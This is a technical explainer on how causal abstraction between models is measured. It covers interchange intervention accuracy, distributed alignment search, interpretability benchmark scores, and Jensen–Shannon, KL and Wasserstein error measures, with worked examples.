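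Each input is spread over both units, so neither unit is the right one to swap. A distributed interchange intervention swaps the component along a direction in the space of activations. It rotates the hidden values of both runs into new coordinates, replaces one coordinate of the base with that of the source, rotates the result back, and lets the run continue. If we rotate by −20 degrees here, the new coordinates are x1 and x2. The base has coordinates (0, 1), the source has (1, 1), and swapping the first coordinate gives (1, 1). Rotating this back gives the hidden state for the ordinary input (true, true), and the network predicts "true". All 32 tests now agree, with the network's weights unchanged.

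In a real network, nobody knows the rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which the 2023 paper introduces, finds one by gradient descent. It holds the network and the algorithm fixed and adjusts only the rotation, so that the network's outputs after each swap come closer to the algorithm's. The IIA formula stays the same except that the swap is distributed. With k variables swapped at once, each from its own source, the sum runs over a base and k sources, and the divisor becomes n to the power k + 1.

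Geiger and colleagues tried this on a task called hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The natural algorithm computes whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. In a trained network with 16 units per layer, the best alignment that used whole units had an IIA of 0.73, while DAS found one with an IIA of 1.00. These scores are from the data used to fit the rotation, and a flexible enough search can raise IIA even in an untrained network.

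### From a percentage to a degree of abstraction

IIA began as a practical score with no place in the theory of approximate abstraction. Geiger, Potts and Icard (2023) gave it one in *Causal Abstraction for Faithful Model Interpretation* by replacing the maximum used by Beckers and colleagues with a mean. A high-level model is an α-on-average abstraction if the distance between the two routes, averaged uniformly over the interventions that have a counterpart, is at most α. When α is zero, the abstraction is exact.

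Their theorem connecting this to IIA uses α where it should use 1 − α. Under the theorem, an IIA of α makes the algorithm an α-on-average abstraction, where the distance is 0 for equal states and 1 for unequal ones. But IIA is the proportion of agreements, while the average distance is the proportion of disagreements, so the AND network with 81.25% IIA has an average distance of 0.1875. Read literally, the theorem gives a perfect network the weakest possible guarantee. It also uses a distance between whole high-level states, whereas IIA compares only outputs.

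The expanded version of the paper, which appeared in a journal in 2025, avoids both problems with a more general definition. Geiger and colleagues now measure how well one model approximates another by

S over i ~ P of Sim( τ(L(i)), H(ω(i)) )

This is closely related to the general error formula. The user chooses the comparison function Sim, the distribution P over the low-level interventions for which ω is defined, and the statistic S, but ω must still preserve order.

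To get IIA, let Sim be 1 when the outputs match and 0 otherwise, let P be uniform over the interchange interventions, and let S be the mean. The same formula gives the deterministic distance of Beckers and colleagues if Sim is their metric, P gives every allowed intervention some weight, and S is the maximum. But their measure uses the most favourable context map, while IIA fixes the match between inputs beforehand by giving the algorithm and the network the same question.

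### Values, weights and outputs

An interchange intervention only puts values into a network that some real input produces there. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, note that several earlier studies count this as an advantage over adding noise or setting units to a constant, since a network may react to unnatural values in ways unrelated to its normal operation. Comparing the network with the algorithm also requires knowing which hidden values mean "V1 is true", and nobody knows that in advance. Using values from real inputs solves this problem, because the 2025 definition stipulates that the value the hidden units take on an input stands for the value the algorithm's variable takes on the same input. Hidden values that no input produces have no high-level meaning under this definition.

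The drawback is that IIA doesn't test those other values. For instance, how the AND network behaves with h1 at 0.3 has no effect on its score. Values that each occur on some input may also never occur together. For example, the swap above left the network with h1 = 0.45 and h2 = 0.50, a combination that no input produces.

IIA also gives every pair of inputs the same weight. With 10,000 inputs there are 100 million ordered pairs, so in practice researchers sample them, and the score depends on which pairs they sample. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) show in *Interpretability at Scale* how much this affects what a score means. They gave Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter language model, an amount of money and asked whether it lay between two bounds, then used a version of DAS to test four possible algorithms. With a random rotation in place of the learned one, two of the algorithms scored about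 0.50 and the other two about 0.60, because the swaps changed the right answer less often for the second two. With learned rotations, the best scores were 0.90 and 0.86 for the first two algorithms and 0.70 and 0.72 for the others, so the 0.72 is a modest gain over the 0.60 from a random rotation.

Uniform weighting favors multi-source swaps when a test can swap several variables at once. For a small version of hierarchical equality with three possible objects, Geiger and colleagues count 81 inputs, 81² swaps from one source and 81³ swaps from two sources. A uniform draw from these is a two-source swap more than 97% of the time. Geiger and colleagues say other distributions may be useful, depending on the application.

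The comparison of outputs is yes or no, so a near miss counts the same as a large error, as the zeros in the AND network showed. A swap that cuts the network's confidence in the right answer from 99% to 51% still counts as full agreement under IIA.

### Why 100% can hide a wrong intermediate step

A network with a single binary input x shows a more serious consequence of comparing only outputs. In the proposed algorithm, A copies x, B copies A, and the answer copies B. The network has two hidden units, a and b, which both copy x directly. Its output is 1 if an odd number of x, a and b are 1.

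Without intervention all three are equal, so the output is x. If we swap a alone, x and b are still equal and cancel, which leaves the value of a from the source. The algorithm gives the same answer, since a new value of A passes through B to the output. Swapping b alone works in the same way. The outputs match in all eight tests, so IIA is 100% for both variables.

But the network has no chain from a to b. If a is set to 1 when x is 0, b stays at 0, while B in the algorithm becomes 1. Any distance that included B would detect this error. Swapping both units, each from its own source, would also detect it. The algorithm's answer is then the source value of B, but the network's answer also depends on x and a, and the two answers differ in half of the eight cases. The formula in the 2022 paper misses the error because it tests one variable at a time and first removes the algorithm's other intermediate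 variables. The later definition includes swaps of several variables and would detect the error if those swaps were run.

Even for a single variable, a perfect IIA doesn't establish what the units store. In the paper that introduced DAS, Geiger and colleagues studied the language model BERT on pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". The proposed variable records whether the first word entails the second, and DAS found a subspace for it with an IIA of 1.00. A second rotation within that subspace isolated the identity of a single word, with an IIA of up to 0.98. The subspace seems to hold the two words rather than the relation between them, and the rest of the network can compute the relation from the words. The same check on the hierarchical equality network scored about 0.51, close to chance, so that network does seem to store the relation itself.

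### Scores in 2025 and 2026

IIA is a standard score for methods for finding a variable inside a language model. In one track of *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, participants submit a location in the network and a way of splitting its activations into features. Mueller and colleagues then run swaps on a fixed set of input pairs. One of their algorithms adds two-digit numbers by carrying the one. If the base is "17 + 25" and the source is "30 + 47", only the base has a carry, so swapping the carry variable makes the algorithm give 32 instead of 42. The pair counts as a success if the language model also answers 32 after the swap.

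The base and source inputs are paired so that different variables predict different answers. In a multiple-choice question, a model might first find the position of the right option and then look up its letter. Suppose the right option is fourth in the base, with letters A to D, and first in the source, with letters W to Z. Replacing the base's position with the source's should produce A, the first letter in the base, while replacing the answer should produce W. Randomly chosen pairs can miss such cases, and then a location that holds the answer could be mistaken for one that holds the position.

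These scores are percentages at the best layer. DAS learns a rotation, and the other methods learn which of a given set of features to swap. Those features are single neurons, principal components (the directions in which activations vary most), or the features of a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents each activation vector as a long list of features with few active at once.

| Method | Answer position, Gemma-2 2B | Answer position, Llama-3.1 8B | Carry, Gemma-2 2B | Carry, Llama-3.1 8B |
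|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 88 | 84 | 35 | 65 |
| Selected neurons | 80 | 82 | 43 | 58 |
| Selected principal components | 81 | 83 | 44 | 56 |
| Selected autoencoder features | 70 | 67 | 44 | 55 |

The answer-position scores, which come from easy school science questions, support the two-step algorithm fairly well, though DAS falls to 76 and 74 when averaged over layers. The carry scores are much lower, even though Llama answers 96% of the additions correctly. The model may add in some other way, or it may have a carry variable that none of these methods found. Low IIA is consistent with both. Wu and colleagues likewise note that their own method's failure to find a structure does not prove that the structure is missing.

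The benchmark leaves out every pair in which the model answers the base or the source wrongly. This keeps the model's mistakes from lowering the score of an algorithm that always gives the right answer, but the score then describes the model only on inputs it answers correctly. In the Alpaca study, the two-boundary algorithm still reached 0.71 on inputs that the model got wrong, compared with 0.88 on those it got right, so some of the mechanism may also operate when the model fails. For one task, identifying who received an object in a sentence, the benchmark replaces IIA with the squared difference between the scores that the algorithm predicts and those the network produces, so the size of an error matters.

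The benchmark was also the basis of a 2025 shared task. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that only one team entered the track for causal variables, with two methods. The team achieved significant gains by using low-dimensional and non-linear projections instead of the rotation that DAS uses. The organisers added a task called RAVEL, which tests whether a method can separate a city's country, continent and language.

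*PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026) uses IIA both to choose where to intervene and to score the result. Its method records how each candidate location affects the output and matches these effects to those of the algorithm's variables, which avoids training a rotation at every location. On multiple-choice questions with Gemma-2 2B, a full search with DAS reached an average IIA of 0.896 and took about 510 minutes. DAS restricted to the layers that PLOT selected reached 0.875 in 25 minutes, and PLOT without any learned rotation reached 0.861. The weakest variant's IIA for the answer position averaged 0.43 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.34.

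On two smaller tasks, Chang and colleagues score pairs that change the variable separately from pairs that don't, then weight the two groups equally. For the first AND network, this would give 75% on swaps that change the variable and 87.5% on the rest. The split makes scores easier to interpret. In their binary addition task, a changed carry always changes the sum, so an intervention with no effect would score 0 on pairs that change the carry and 1 on the rest, or 0.5 overall. PLOT's scores of 0.767 to 0.936 are therefore about 53% to 87% of the possible gain over that baseline. DAS reached 0.991.

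PLOT also uses a looser definition of a swap. It moves each chosen location by an adjustable multiple of the difference between base and source, so the new value can fall short of the source value or overshoot it. Some of its interventions may therefore use values that no real input produces, which the original definition rules out. Even on the same input pairs, an IIA from PLOT and one from a strict swap measure slightly different things. Chang and colleagues write that a high IIA supports a proposed match on the pairs tested but does not by itself establish an exact abstraction.

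## Why does the category-theoretic measure use the Jensen–Shannon distance?

Models are often simplified in stages. One person reduces a detailed model to a medium-sized one, and someone else later reduces that to a small one. After measuring the error of each stage, they would like to know how far the small model can be from the detailed one without running all the interventions again. Rischel and Weichwald designed their measure so that this overall error is at most the sum of the two stage errors. They proved this with category theory, the mathematics of maps and how they combine, but the measure itself uses only probability distributions.

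### Models as kernels

A model in their framework has finitely many variables, each with finitely many values, and no equations. For every subset of the variables, it has a kernel, a function that returns a probability distribution for each input. The input is a setting of the subset, and the output is the joint distribution of all the variables after an intervention that sets the subset to those values. Any finite structural causal model with probabilities over contexts gives such kernels. The probability of each state after an intervention is the total probability of the contexts that lead to that state. In the sum model, the high-level kernel for S maps the input 4 to a distribution with all its probability on S = 4, Y = 4.

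This step discards individual contexts, so there is no context map to choose. Two models that use the same coin in opposite ways have identical kernels, so their error is zero.

A transformation from a low-level to a high-level model assigns each high-level variable a group of low-level variables and adds two maps:

- The **measurement function** goes up. It turns low-level states into high-level states, as τ does.
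- The **intervention kernel** goes down. For each setting of some high-level variables, it gives a probability distribution over settings of the matching low-level groups.

In the sum model, the intervention kernel could turn "set S to 4" into the pairs (1, 3), (2, 2) and (3, 1) with probability 1/3 each. The kernel serves the same purpose as the intervention distribution of Beckers and colleagues, but it is part of the transformation itself, so every high-level intervention has an implementation. However, the kernel always sets whole groups of variables, so setting X1 alone remains untested.

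### The error

Write H(j) for the distribution that the high-level model predicts under intervention j, k for the intervention kernel and L for the low-level model. The error of the transformation is

max over j of JS( H(j), τ(L(k(j))) )

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance and j runs over every setting of every subset of the high-level variables, including the empty subset. To get the second distribution, draw a low-level intervention from k(j), run the low-level model and map the result up.

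In the spoiled sum model, Y jumps to 7 when X1 is 1 and X2 is 3. With equal weights on the three pairs, "set S to 4" leads to Y = 7 a third of the time, while the high-level model always predicts Y = 4. The Jensen–Shannon distance between the two is 0.44 (with logarithms to base 2). Doing nothing gives 0.19 and every other intervention gives less, so the error, which is the largest distance, is 0.44. If the kernel gives (1, 3) a weight of only 0.01, the distance for "set S to 4" drops to 0.07 and the error to 0.19. A kernel may also give (1, 3) no weight, which Beckers and colleagues do not permit for an allowed intervention. A low error therefore applies only to a particular way of carrying out the interventions.

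Both distributions cover all the high-level variables jointly, so the distance between them can be large even when each variable's own distribution is correct. Suppose two fair coins always agree in the low-level model but are independent in the high-level model. Each coin has the same distribution in both models, but the Jensen–Shannon distance between the joint distributions is 0.56. Rischel's 2020 thesis had already used the Jensen–Shannon distance in a definition that compares variables pair by pair. *Jointly Learning Consistent Causal Abstractions Over Multiple Interventional Distributions* (2023) adopts that definition.

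### Two air conditioners

Rischel and Weichwald use an example with two air conditioners to show what goes wrong with KL divergence. The settings A1 and A2 are independent, and each is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 100. The temperature T also runs from 1 to 100. In the full model, the probability of T = n is proportional to

- 1/n² if both settings are 100,
- 1/n³ if A1 is 100 and A2 is not,
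- 1/100ⁿ if A1 is not 100.

The simpler one-unit model ignores the effect of A2. When A1 is 100, it mixes the 1/n² distribution (weight 1%) with the 1/n³ distribution (weight 99%), since A2 is 100 one time in a hundred. The constant model ignores A1 as well, so T has the same distribution whatever the settings. That distribution mixes the one-unit model's distribution for A1 = 100 (weight 1%) with the 1/100ⁿ distribution (weight 99%).

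Now set both air conditioners to 100. The three models give these probabilities:

| Temperature | Full model | One-unit model | Constant model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.2% | 83.0% | 98.84% |
| 2 | 15.3% | 10.4% | 1.08% |
| 3 | 6.8% | 3.1% | 0.04% |
| 4 or more | 16.8% | 3.5% | 0.03% |

This intervention maximizes the distance between each pair of models, so the distances under it are the errors of the transformations. The KL and Jensen–Shannon distance rows below match the paper's figures, and the other rows follow from the same definitions. All logarithms are natural.

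| Measure | Full to one-unit | One-unit to constant | Sum | Full to constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 1.52 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.040 | 0.046 | 0.086 | 0.139 |
| Jensen–Shannon distance | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| Total variation | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Wasserstein | 1.79 | 0.36 | 2.16 | 2.16 |

To base 2, the three Jensen–Shannon distances are 0.24, 0.26 and 0.45.

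With KL divergence, two modellers could report errors of 0.22 and 0.39 and have no warning that the combined error is 1.52. This happens because KL divergence averages log ratios using the probabilities of its first distribution, which is the one-unit model in the second step but the full model in the combined comparison. At temperatures of 4 or more, the constant model's probabilities are about a hundredth of the one-unit model's, so the log ratio is about 4.6. The one-unit model reaches those temperatures 3.5% of the time, and the average log ratio under its probabilities is 0.39. The full model reaches them 16.8% of the time, and the average under its probabilities is 1.30. Adding the first step's 0.22 gives the combined 1.52.

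The square root in the Jensen–Shannon distance is also needed to ensure that the combined error is at most the sum of the errors of the two steps. Without it, the two steps' errors add up to 0.086, but the combined error is 0.139. Rischel and Weichwald note that one could still use the divergence and get a bound by summing the square roots.

The paper wrongly gives the constant model a 0.01% chance of a temperature above 1. The definition gives 1.16%, mostly from the 1/100ⁿ distribution, which has weight 99% and itself gives a 1% chance of a temperature above 1. The printed figure may have come from the chance that both settings are 100, which is also 0.01%. The error did not affect the divergences, since a chance of 0.01% would make the combined KL divergence at least 2.9.

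### A recognition game

Rischel and Weichwald use a two-player game to interpret a Jensen–Shannon distance such as 0.37, which has no obvious meaning in degrees or in lost predictions.

1. Player A chooses an intervention and shows it to player B.
2. A tosses a fair coin. Depending on the result, A either carries out the intervention on the real system and measures the variables, or draws their values from the model.
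3. B sees the values but not the coin, and states a probability p that they are real.
4. B scores 1 + log₂ p if they are real and 1 + log₂(1 − p) if they are not.

The paper prints minus signs in the scoring rule, which would reward B for being confidently wrong. A player who always answers 1/2 scores 0, and one who can always tell the two distributions apart scores 1. The best possible average score is the base-2 Jensen–Shannon divergence between the real distribution and the model's. The paper calls this the Jensen–Shannon distance here, but the distance is the square root of the divergence.

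Suppose the full air-conditioner model is reality and B has to recognise the constant model, with both settings at 100. If B sees a temperature of 1, the best answer is 0.38, because the constant model produces that value more often. At 2 it is 0.93, and from 3 upwards it is above 0.99. B's average score is 0.20, whose square root is the 0.45 above.

The game allows one, in principle, to measure a model's error against the real world by experiment, with no ground-truth model to compare it with. It also gives the sum bound a practical use. Let e be the best score that B can achieve against a detailed model, and e′ the best score against a simpler model derived from it by a transformation with error ε. Then

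√e′ ≤ √e + ε

If B can score at most 0.04 against the detailed model and ε is 0.1, B can score at most 0.09 against the simpler one, and finding this bound requires no new experiments. The bound holds only if both models refer to the same experiments. Carrying out a high-level intervention must mean drawing a low-level intervention from the intervention kernel and carrying it out, and making a high-level measurement must mean making a low-level measurement and applying the measurement function to the result. Rischel and Weichwald state these conditions only informally. They also point out that a simpler model can be closer to reality than the model it came from even if ε is positive, since the detailed model has errors of its own.

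### Why the errors add up

The game makes most of the proof easy to follow. Take a detailed, a middle and a simple model, with one transformation from detailed to middle and another from middle to simple. Fix an intervention on the simple model, and consider three distributions over the simple model's states:

- P is the simple model's own prediction.
- Q comes from drawing a middle-level intervention from the kernel, running the middle model and mapping the result up.
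- R comes from drawing a middle-level intervention in the same way, drawing a low-level intervention for it, running the detailed model and mapping the result up twice.

The combined transformation compares P with R, so the aim is to bound JS(P, R).

1. JS(P, Q) is at most the error of the middle-to-simple transformation, by definition.
2. For any one middle-level intervention, the middle model's distribution and the detailed model's, mapped up to the middle level, are at most the detailed-to-middle error apart. This also holds by definition.
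3. Mapping both distributions up to the simple level cannot increase the distance. Player B could have applied the same function before answering, so B gains nothing by seeing only its result.
4. Drawing the middle-level intervention at random cannot raise the distance above its largest value for a single intervention. Even if B knew which one had come up, B's average score could not exceed the best score for the most revealing intervention, and B does no better without knowing. So JS(Q, R) is at most the detailed-to-middle error.
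5. By the triangle inequality, JS(P, R) is at most JS(P, Q) + JS(Q, R), and therefore at most the sum of the two errors.

The argument works for every intervention on the simple model, so it works for the worst one.

KL divergence passes steps 3 and 4 and fails only at step 5. *Markov Categories and Entropy* (2022) helps explain how it can behave well in one kind of composition and badly in another. Suppose a random source feeds a noisy channel. If each is replaced by an approximation, the KL divergence between the final outputs is at most the source's divergence plus the channel's worst-case divergence. No such bound holds for KL divergence when the same part is replaced twice, as happens in successive abstractions. In the air-conditioner example, both steps replace the distribution of T.

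For some divergences, even changes to the source and channel can produce a change in the output larger than their sum. One is the Tsallis divergence of order 2, which averages the ratio of the two probabilities, instead of its logarithm, and subtracts 1. *Markov Categories and Entropy* gives an example in which changes of 0.33 to the source and 0.84 to the channel produce a change of 1.25 in the output.

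Total variation has every property the proof uses, and Méloux and colleagues use it to prove a sum bound for their own measure, provided that the intervention distributions are compatible across levels. So composition rules out KL divergence but does not require the Jensen–Shannon distance. The game does not require it either, because if B only has to answer "real" or "model", B's best chance of being right is one half plus half the total variation distance. This chance is 69% for the full and constant models.

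Rischel and Weichwald treat the Jensen–Shannon distance as replaceable. They write that symmetry is not essential, because the aim is to measure how bad it is to predict one distribution when another is true, and swapping the two can change the answer. They do want a distance of zero to mean that the distributions are identical, since otherwise a "distance" that is zero for every pair would satisfy the theorem.

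The bound has practical limits. Five steps with an error of 0.2 each give a bound of 1, which is uninformative because the base-2 distance never exceeds 1. The bound can also be far higher than the actual error. For example, if one step adds 1 to every prediction of Y and the next subtracts 1, both steps have large errors but their combination has none.

### What goes wrong with Wasserstein distance

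In the air-conditioner table, the Wasserstein distances add up exactly because each step shifts probability towards lower temperatures and all three models use the same temperature scale. With different scales, the bound can fail.

Suppose a middle model predicts temperatures in Celsius and is always 1 degree too high, and a simple model converts those predictions to Fahrenheit without adding any error. The Wasserstein errors of the two steps are 1 and 0, but the simple model is 1.8 degrees Fahrenheit too high, which is more than their sum. The proof fails at step 3 because the measurement function increases the distance between outcomes. Rischel and Weichwald give an even simpler counterexample, in which a map sends two outcomes that are 1 apart to copies that are 2 apart and changes nothing else.

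The usual remedy is to allow only short maps, which never increase the distance between two points, so that the sum bound holds again. The proof above only needs the measurement functions to be short, since drawing interventions at random only averages distances. Alternatively, one can allow stretching and account for it in the bound. If the measurement function from the middle to the simple level stretches distances by a factor of at most k, the combined error is at most the middle-to-simple error plus k times the detailed-to-middle error. In the temperature example, k is 1.8 and the bound is exact. The factor k in the approximation results of Beckers and colleagues also comes from this stretching.

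The same condition appears in newer work that uses distances between outcomes. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) measures high-level errors by squared Euclidean distance, and its theorem bounding the abstraction error assumes that every mechanism is Lipschitz, meaning that it stretches distances by at most a fixed factor.

The Jensen–Shannon distance needs no such condition, since relabelling outcomes from Celsius to Fahrenheit leaves it unchanged.

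### Should the user have to choose a metric?

In Rischel and Weichwald's terms, the approach of Beckers and colleagues roughly amounts to replacing the Jensen–Shannon distance with the Wasserstein distance. A context map pairs low-level with high-level results, which gives one way of moving probability from one distribution to the other, but the same map must be used for every intervention. The expected distance can therefore be larger than the Wasserstein distance, but never smaller. Both distances require specifying how far apart two outcomes are.

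Rischel and Weichwald would rather not require a metric from a modeller who has only just invented the variables. In a chain of models, someone would also have to choose a metric at every level and check that the maps between levels do not increase distances. Rischel and Weichwald accept that a version of their theory with metrics is possible, and say they left it out to keep the presentation clear.

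The counterargument is that some errors matter more than others, and a measure that doesn't distinguish between them will sometimes rank models badly. In the spoiled sum model, the error is 0.44 whether the bad pair sends Y to 7 or to 5. For deterministic models with finely divided values, almost any inaccuracy produces the worst possible score, so predicting 20.1 degrees instead of 20.0 counts as badly as predicting 90. For this reason, Beckers and colleagues hold that the choice of metric depends on the application. Felekis and colleagues also assume that a metric is available, though theirs is between high-level distributions.

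This objection seems right when the variables are physical quantities. Temperatures have a natural scale, and a user usually knows whether a tenth of a degree matters. The objection is weaker for variables such as the four wind states in the El Niño model, which an algorithm produced and which have no obvious order. Counting every confusion between those states equally at least avoids having to invent a number for each one.

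A user of the Jensen–Shannon distance can still ignore some differences by merging values before comparing the models. Rounding temperatures to whole degrees, for example, makes 20.0 and 20.1 identical, and by step 3 of the proof merging never increases the error. But merging cannot express how much a difference matters, and values on either side of a rounding boundary, such as 20.4 and 20.6, still count as completely different. Merging all temperatures within a degree of each other would not work either, because 20 would then equal 21, 21 would equal 22, and so on until every temperature was the same.

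## Which other divergences between distributions have been used?

Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas based a family of measures on the pairwise definition in Rischel's 2020 thesis. Some other researchers replaced the Jensen–Shannon distance with KL divergence, mainly because KL is easier to minimise. Others let the background conditions change as well as the interventions.

### One set to change, another to watch

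Take two sets of high-level variables, A and B, with no variable in common. We intervene on A and observe B. The pairwise error is

max over (A, B) of max over a of JS( τ_B(L(B | a)), H(B | τ_A(a)) )

Here a is a setting of the low-level variables that correspond to A, and L(B | a) is the resulting distribution of the low-level variables that correspond to B. τ_A and τ_B are the parts of the abstraction map that compute A and B.

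This version has no intervention kernel, so it tests every low-level setting separately. In the spoiled sum model, the pair (1, 3) therefore gives the maximum distance of 1 (with base-2 logarithms). The distance is 0.44 when a kernel averages over the three ways to make 4.

*Towards Computing an Optimal Abstraction for Structural Causal Models* (Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas, 2022) gives an example about lung cancer. The low-level model contains environmental stress, smoking and cancer. Stress affects 20% of people. Without stress, the chance of cancer is 10% for non-smokers and 60% for smokers, and stress adds 10 percentage points to each. In the high-level model, which leaves out stress, the chances are 20% and 70%.

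| Intervention | Cancer, low-level model | Cancer, high-level model | Jensen–Shannon distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| nobody smokes | 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 20% = 12% | 20% | 0.0775 |
| everybody smokes | 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 70% = 62% | 70% | 0.060 |

The error is the larger distance, which the paper gives as 0.077. The high-level model overestimates by 8 points in both rows, but the Jensen–Shannon distance is larger when cancer is rarer. These figures use natural logarithms; with base 2, the error would be 0.093. The formula in the paper's appendix omits the square root, which would make the error 0.006. *Jointly Learning Consistent Causal Abstractions Over Multiple Interventional Distributions* includes the square root.

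The smoking rate is 24% in the low-level model and 80% in the high-level model. This difference doesn't affect the score, because the test fixes smoking by intervention. If we correct the high-level cancer risks to 12% and 62%, the pairwise error is zero, while Rischel and Weichwald's error, which also compares the models without an intervention, is 0.41. Zennaro and colleagues see this insensitivity as useful when populations shift, but as a problem for anyone who wants to infer from a cancer diagnosis whether the patient smokes. The insensitivity also depends on which pairs are included. Setting cancer and observing smoking would again give an error of 0.41, but the 2022 definition excludes pairs in which the intervention cannot affect the observed variable.

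### Why consistency is not enough

A high-level model with only one possible state has a pairwise error of zero, since both routes always end in that state. If we choose a model by minimising the error alone, we may therefore choose one that predicts nothing.

The 2022 paper proposes adding a penalty for lost information. It reconstructs the low-level distribution from the high-level distribution without intervention, spreading the probability of each high-level state evenly over the low-level states that map to it. The penalty is the Jensen–Shannon distance between this reconstruction and the true low-level distribution.

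| High-level model | Consistency error | Information loss |
|---|---|---|
| correct cancer risks, 80% smokers | 0 | 0.44 |
| the same model with both variables' labels swapped | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| a single state | 0 | 0.37 |
| correct cancer risks, 20% smokers | 0 | 0.24 |

The one-state model gets a lower penalty than a model that gets every effect of smoking right but has the wrong number of smokers. Swapping the labels, so that smokers count as non-smokers and cancer counts as no cancer, also lowers the penalty, because the high-level model then assigns its 80% to the larger group. The penalty measures how well one can recover the population, not how well one can predict what an intervention will do.

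### Four pairs of routes

Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas (2023), in *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning*, bring interventions into the measurement of information loss. They allow movement between the levels in both directions:

```
high-level setting of A --- high-level model --> high-level outcome for B
        |   ^                                          |   ^
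 spread |   | map up                            spread |   | map up
        v   |                                          v   |
low-level setting of A  --- low-level model ---> low-level outcome for B
```

"Spread" again means dividing probability evenly over all the low-level values that map to the same high-level value. The paper acknowledges that an even division may be physically meaningless. Four measures result, each the Jensen–Shannon distance between the ends of two routes:

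| Measure | One route | The other route | Level of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional consistency (IC) | low-level model → map up | map up → high-level model | high |
| Interventional information loss (IIL) | low-level model | map up → high-level model → spread | low |
| Interventional superresolution information loss (ISIL) | high-level model | spread → low-level model → map up | high |
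| Interventional superresolution consistency (ISC) | high-level model → spread | spread → low-level model | low |

IC is the pairwise error from Rischel's thesis. Both consistency measures compare two routes, each of which moves between the low-level and high-level models once. Both information-loss measures compare a route that stays within one model with a route that goes through the other model and back.

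Two versions of the sum model show how the four distances differ when we set S and observe Y. One is the spoiled model. The other is the original, exact model, except that the high-level Y records only whether the value is in the range 0–3 or 4–7. The distances use base-2 logarithms.

| | IC | IIL | ISIL | ISC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoiled sum model | 1 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Exact sum model with a coarser Y | 0 | 0.74 | 0 | 0.74 |

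In the top row, IC and IIL test (1, 3) alone, while ISIL and ISC average it with the other two pairs that sum to 4. In the bottom row, the high-level model correctly predicts "4–7" after S is set to 4. Spreading this prediction evenly gives 4, 5, 6 and 7 a probability of 1/4 each, although the low-level outcome is certainly 4. Only the measures that compare low-level outcomes detect this loss of detail. Despite their names, these include ISC but not ISIL.

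IIL is never smaller than any of the other three measures, and ISIL is never larger than any of them. The paper proves this from the fact that neither mapping up nor averaging can increase a Jensen–Shannon distance. So ISIL must be zero whenever IC is, as it is for a one-state model. The paper says that only IC is zero for a one-state model, which contradicts this ordering.

Although the measures are ordered, minimising them can select different abstractions. In one experiment, Zennaro and colleagues start from a large model of lung cancer and its related conditions, and a small model in which smoking affects a health index. They choose the map to the health index and one of three candidate mechanisms for the small model, once by minimising IC and once by minimising IIL. They then use each result to predict the health index, and separately to predict car accidents by mapping the predicted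 index back into the large model and continuing from there.

| Probability | Smoking = 0 | Smoking = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Good index, lowest IC: large model / small model | 0.607 / 0.600 | 0.797 / 0.797 |
| Good index, lowest IIL: large model / small model | 0.413 / 0.498 | 0.681 / 0.799 |
| Car accident, large model alone | 0.679 | 0.766 |
| Car accident, through the lowest-IC abstraction | 0.256 | 0.341 |
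| Car accident, through the lowest-IIL abstraction | 0.427 | 0.680 |

("Good" here stands for an index of 1. The large model's figure changes between the top two rows because the map to the index changes.)

The abstraction with the lowest IC predicts the index almost perfectly but the accident rates badly. The one with the lowest IIL is worse on the index and better on accident rates, as predicted in the paper. The paper compares only the rates, not the effect of smoking on them. In the large model, smoking raises the accident probability by 0.087, compared with 0.085 in the lowest-IC abstraction and 0.253 in the lowest-IIL abstraction. The lowest-IC abstraction is therefore more accurate about the effect of smoking here, though that may be luck, since neither measure compares effects on accidents.

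### Averaging a KL divergence over interventions

In *Targeted Reduction of Causal Models*, Kekić, Schölkopf and Besserve (2023) try to explain one quantity in a large simulation through a few high-level causes. In their opening example, springs connect a set of masses, and the quantity is the final horizontal speed of the centre of mass. That speed depends only on the sum of the horizontal forces over time, so a very small model can predict it.

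Their interventions add a number to a variable's equation and leave its other causes in place, as a push does. Fixing many variables at once would block the effects of those further upstream. The error is

average over i of KL( τ(L(i)) ‖ H(ω(i)) )

where L(i) and H(ω(i)) are now distributions, and the user chooses the probability of each intervention i. Kekić and colleagues use an average because they care about typical performance more than the worst case. They prefer KL divergence to Jensen–Shannon because it has a simple formula for Gaussian distributions.

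If both distributions are Gaussian with standard deviation σ and their means differ by δ, the divergence is δ²/(2σ²) in natural logarithms. A prediction that is off by one standard deviation scores 0.5, and one that is off by two scores 2. The score keeps growing as mistakes get larger, whereas the Jensen–Shannon distance levels off. Mistakes are measured relative to the noise, so halving σ in both models quadruples the score for the same mistake.

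The error also splits into two nonnegative parts. One measures how well the high-level model predicts the distribution of the causes, and the other measures how well it predicts the target given the causes. The total is therefore an upper bound on the average divergence for the target alone, so a small total guarantees good predictions of the target on average. A large total may come entirely from error in predicting the distribution of the causes.

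Dyer, Bishop and colleagues (2024), in *Interventionally Consistent Surrogates for Complex Simulation Models*, use the same average to compare a computationally intensive simulator with a substitute, or surrogate, that takes less compute to run. Their definition allows any divergence, but in practice they use KL divergence with the simulator's mapped-up distribution first and the surrogate's second, the same order as Kekić and colleagues use.

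This order is convenient because the divergence is then a cross-entropy minus the simulator's entropy. The cross-entropy is the average of −log q, where q is the probability the surrogate gives to an outcome the simulator produced. Estimating it takes only sample runs of the simulator and a formula for the surrogate's probabilities. The entropy is the same for every surrogate, so one can rank surrogates by cross-entropy alone.

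The drawback is that the cross-entropy does not show how large the KL divergence is. In a test on a simulated epidemic, with and without lockdowns, the best surrogate had a cross-entropy of about 1,990, and one of the same type trained only on runs without lockdowns had about 8,400. The difference of roughly 6,400 is a difference in KL divergence, but the 1,990 could be almost all entropy or almost all divergence.

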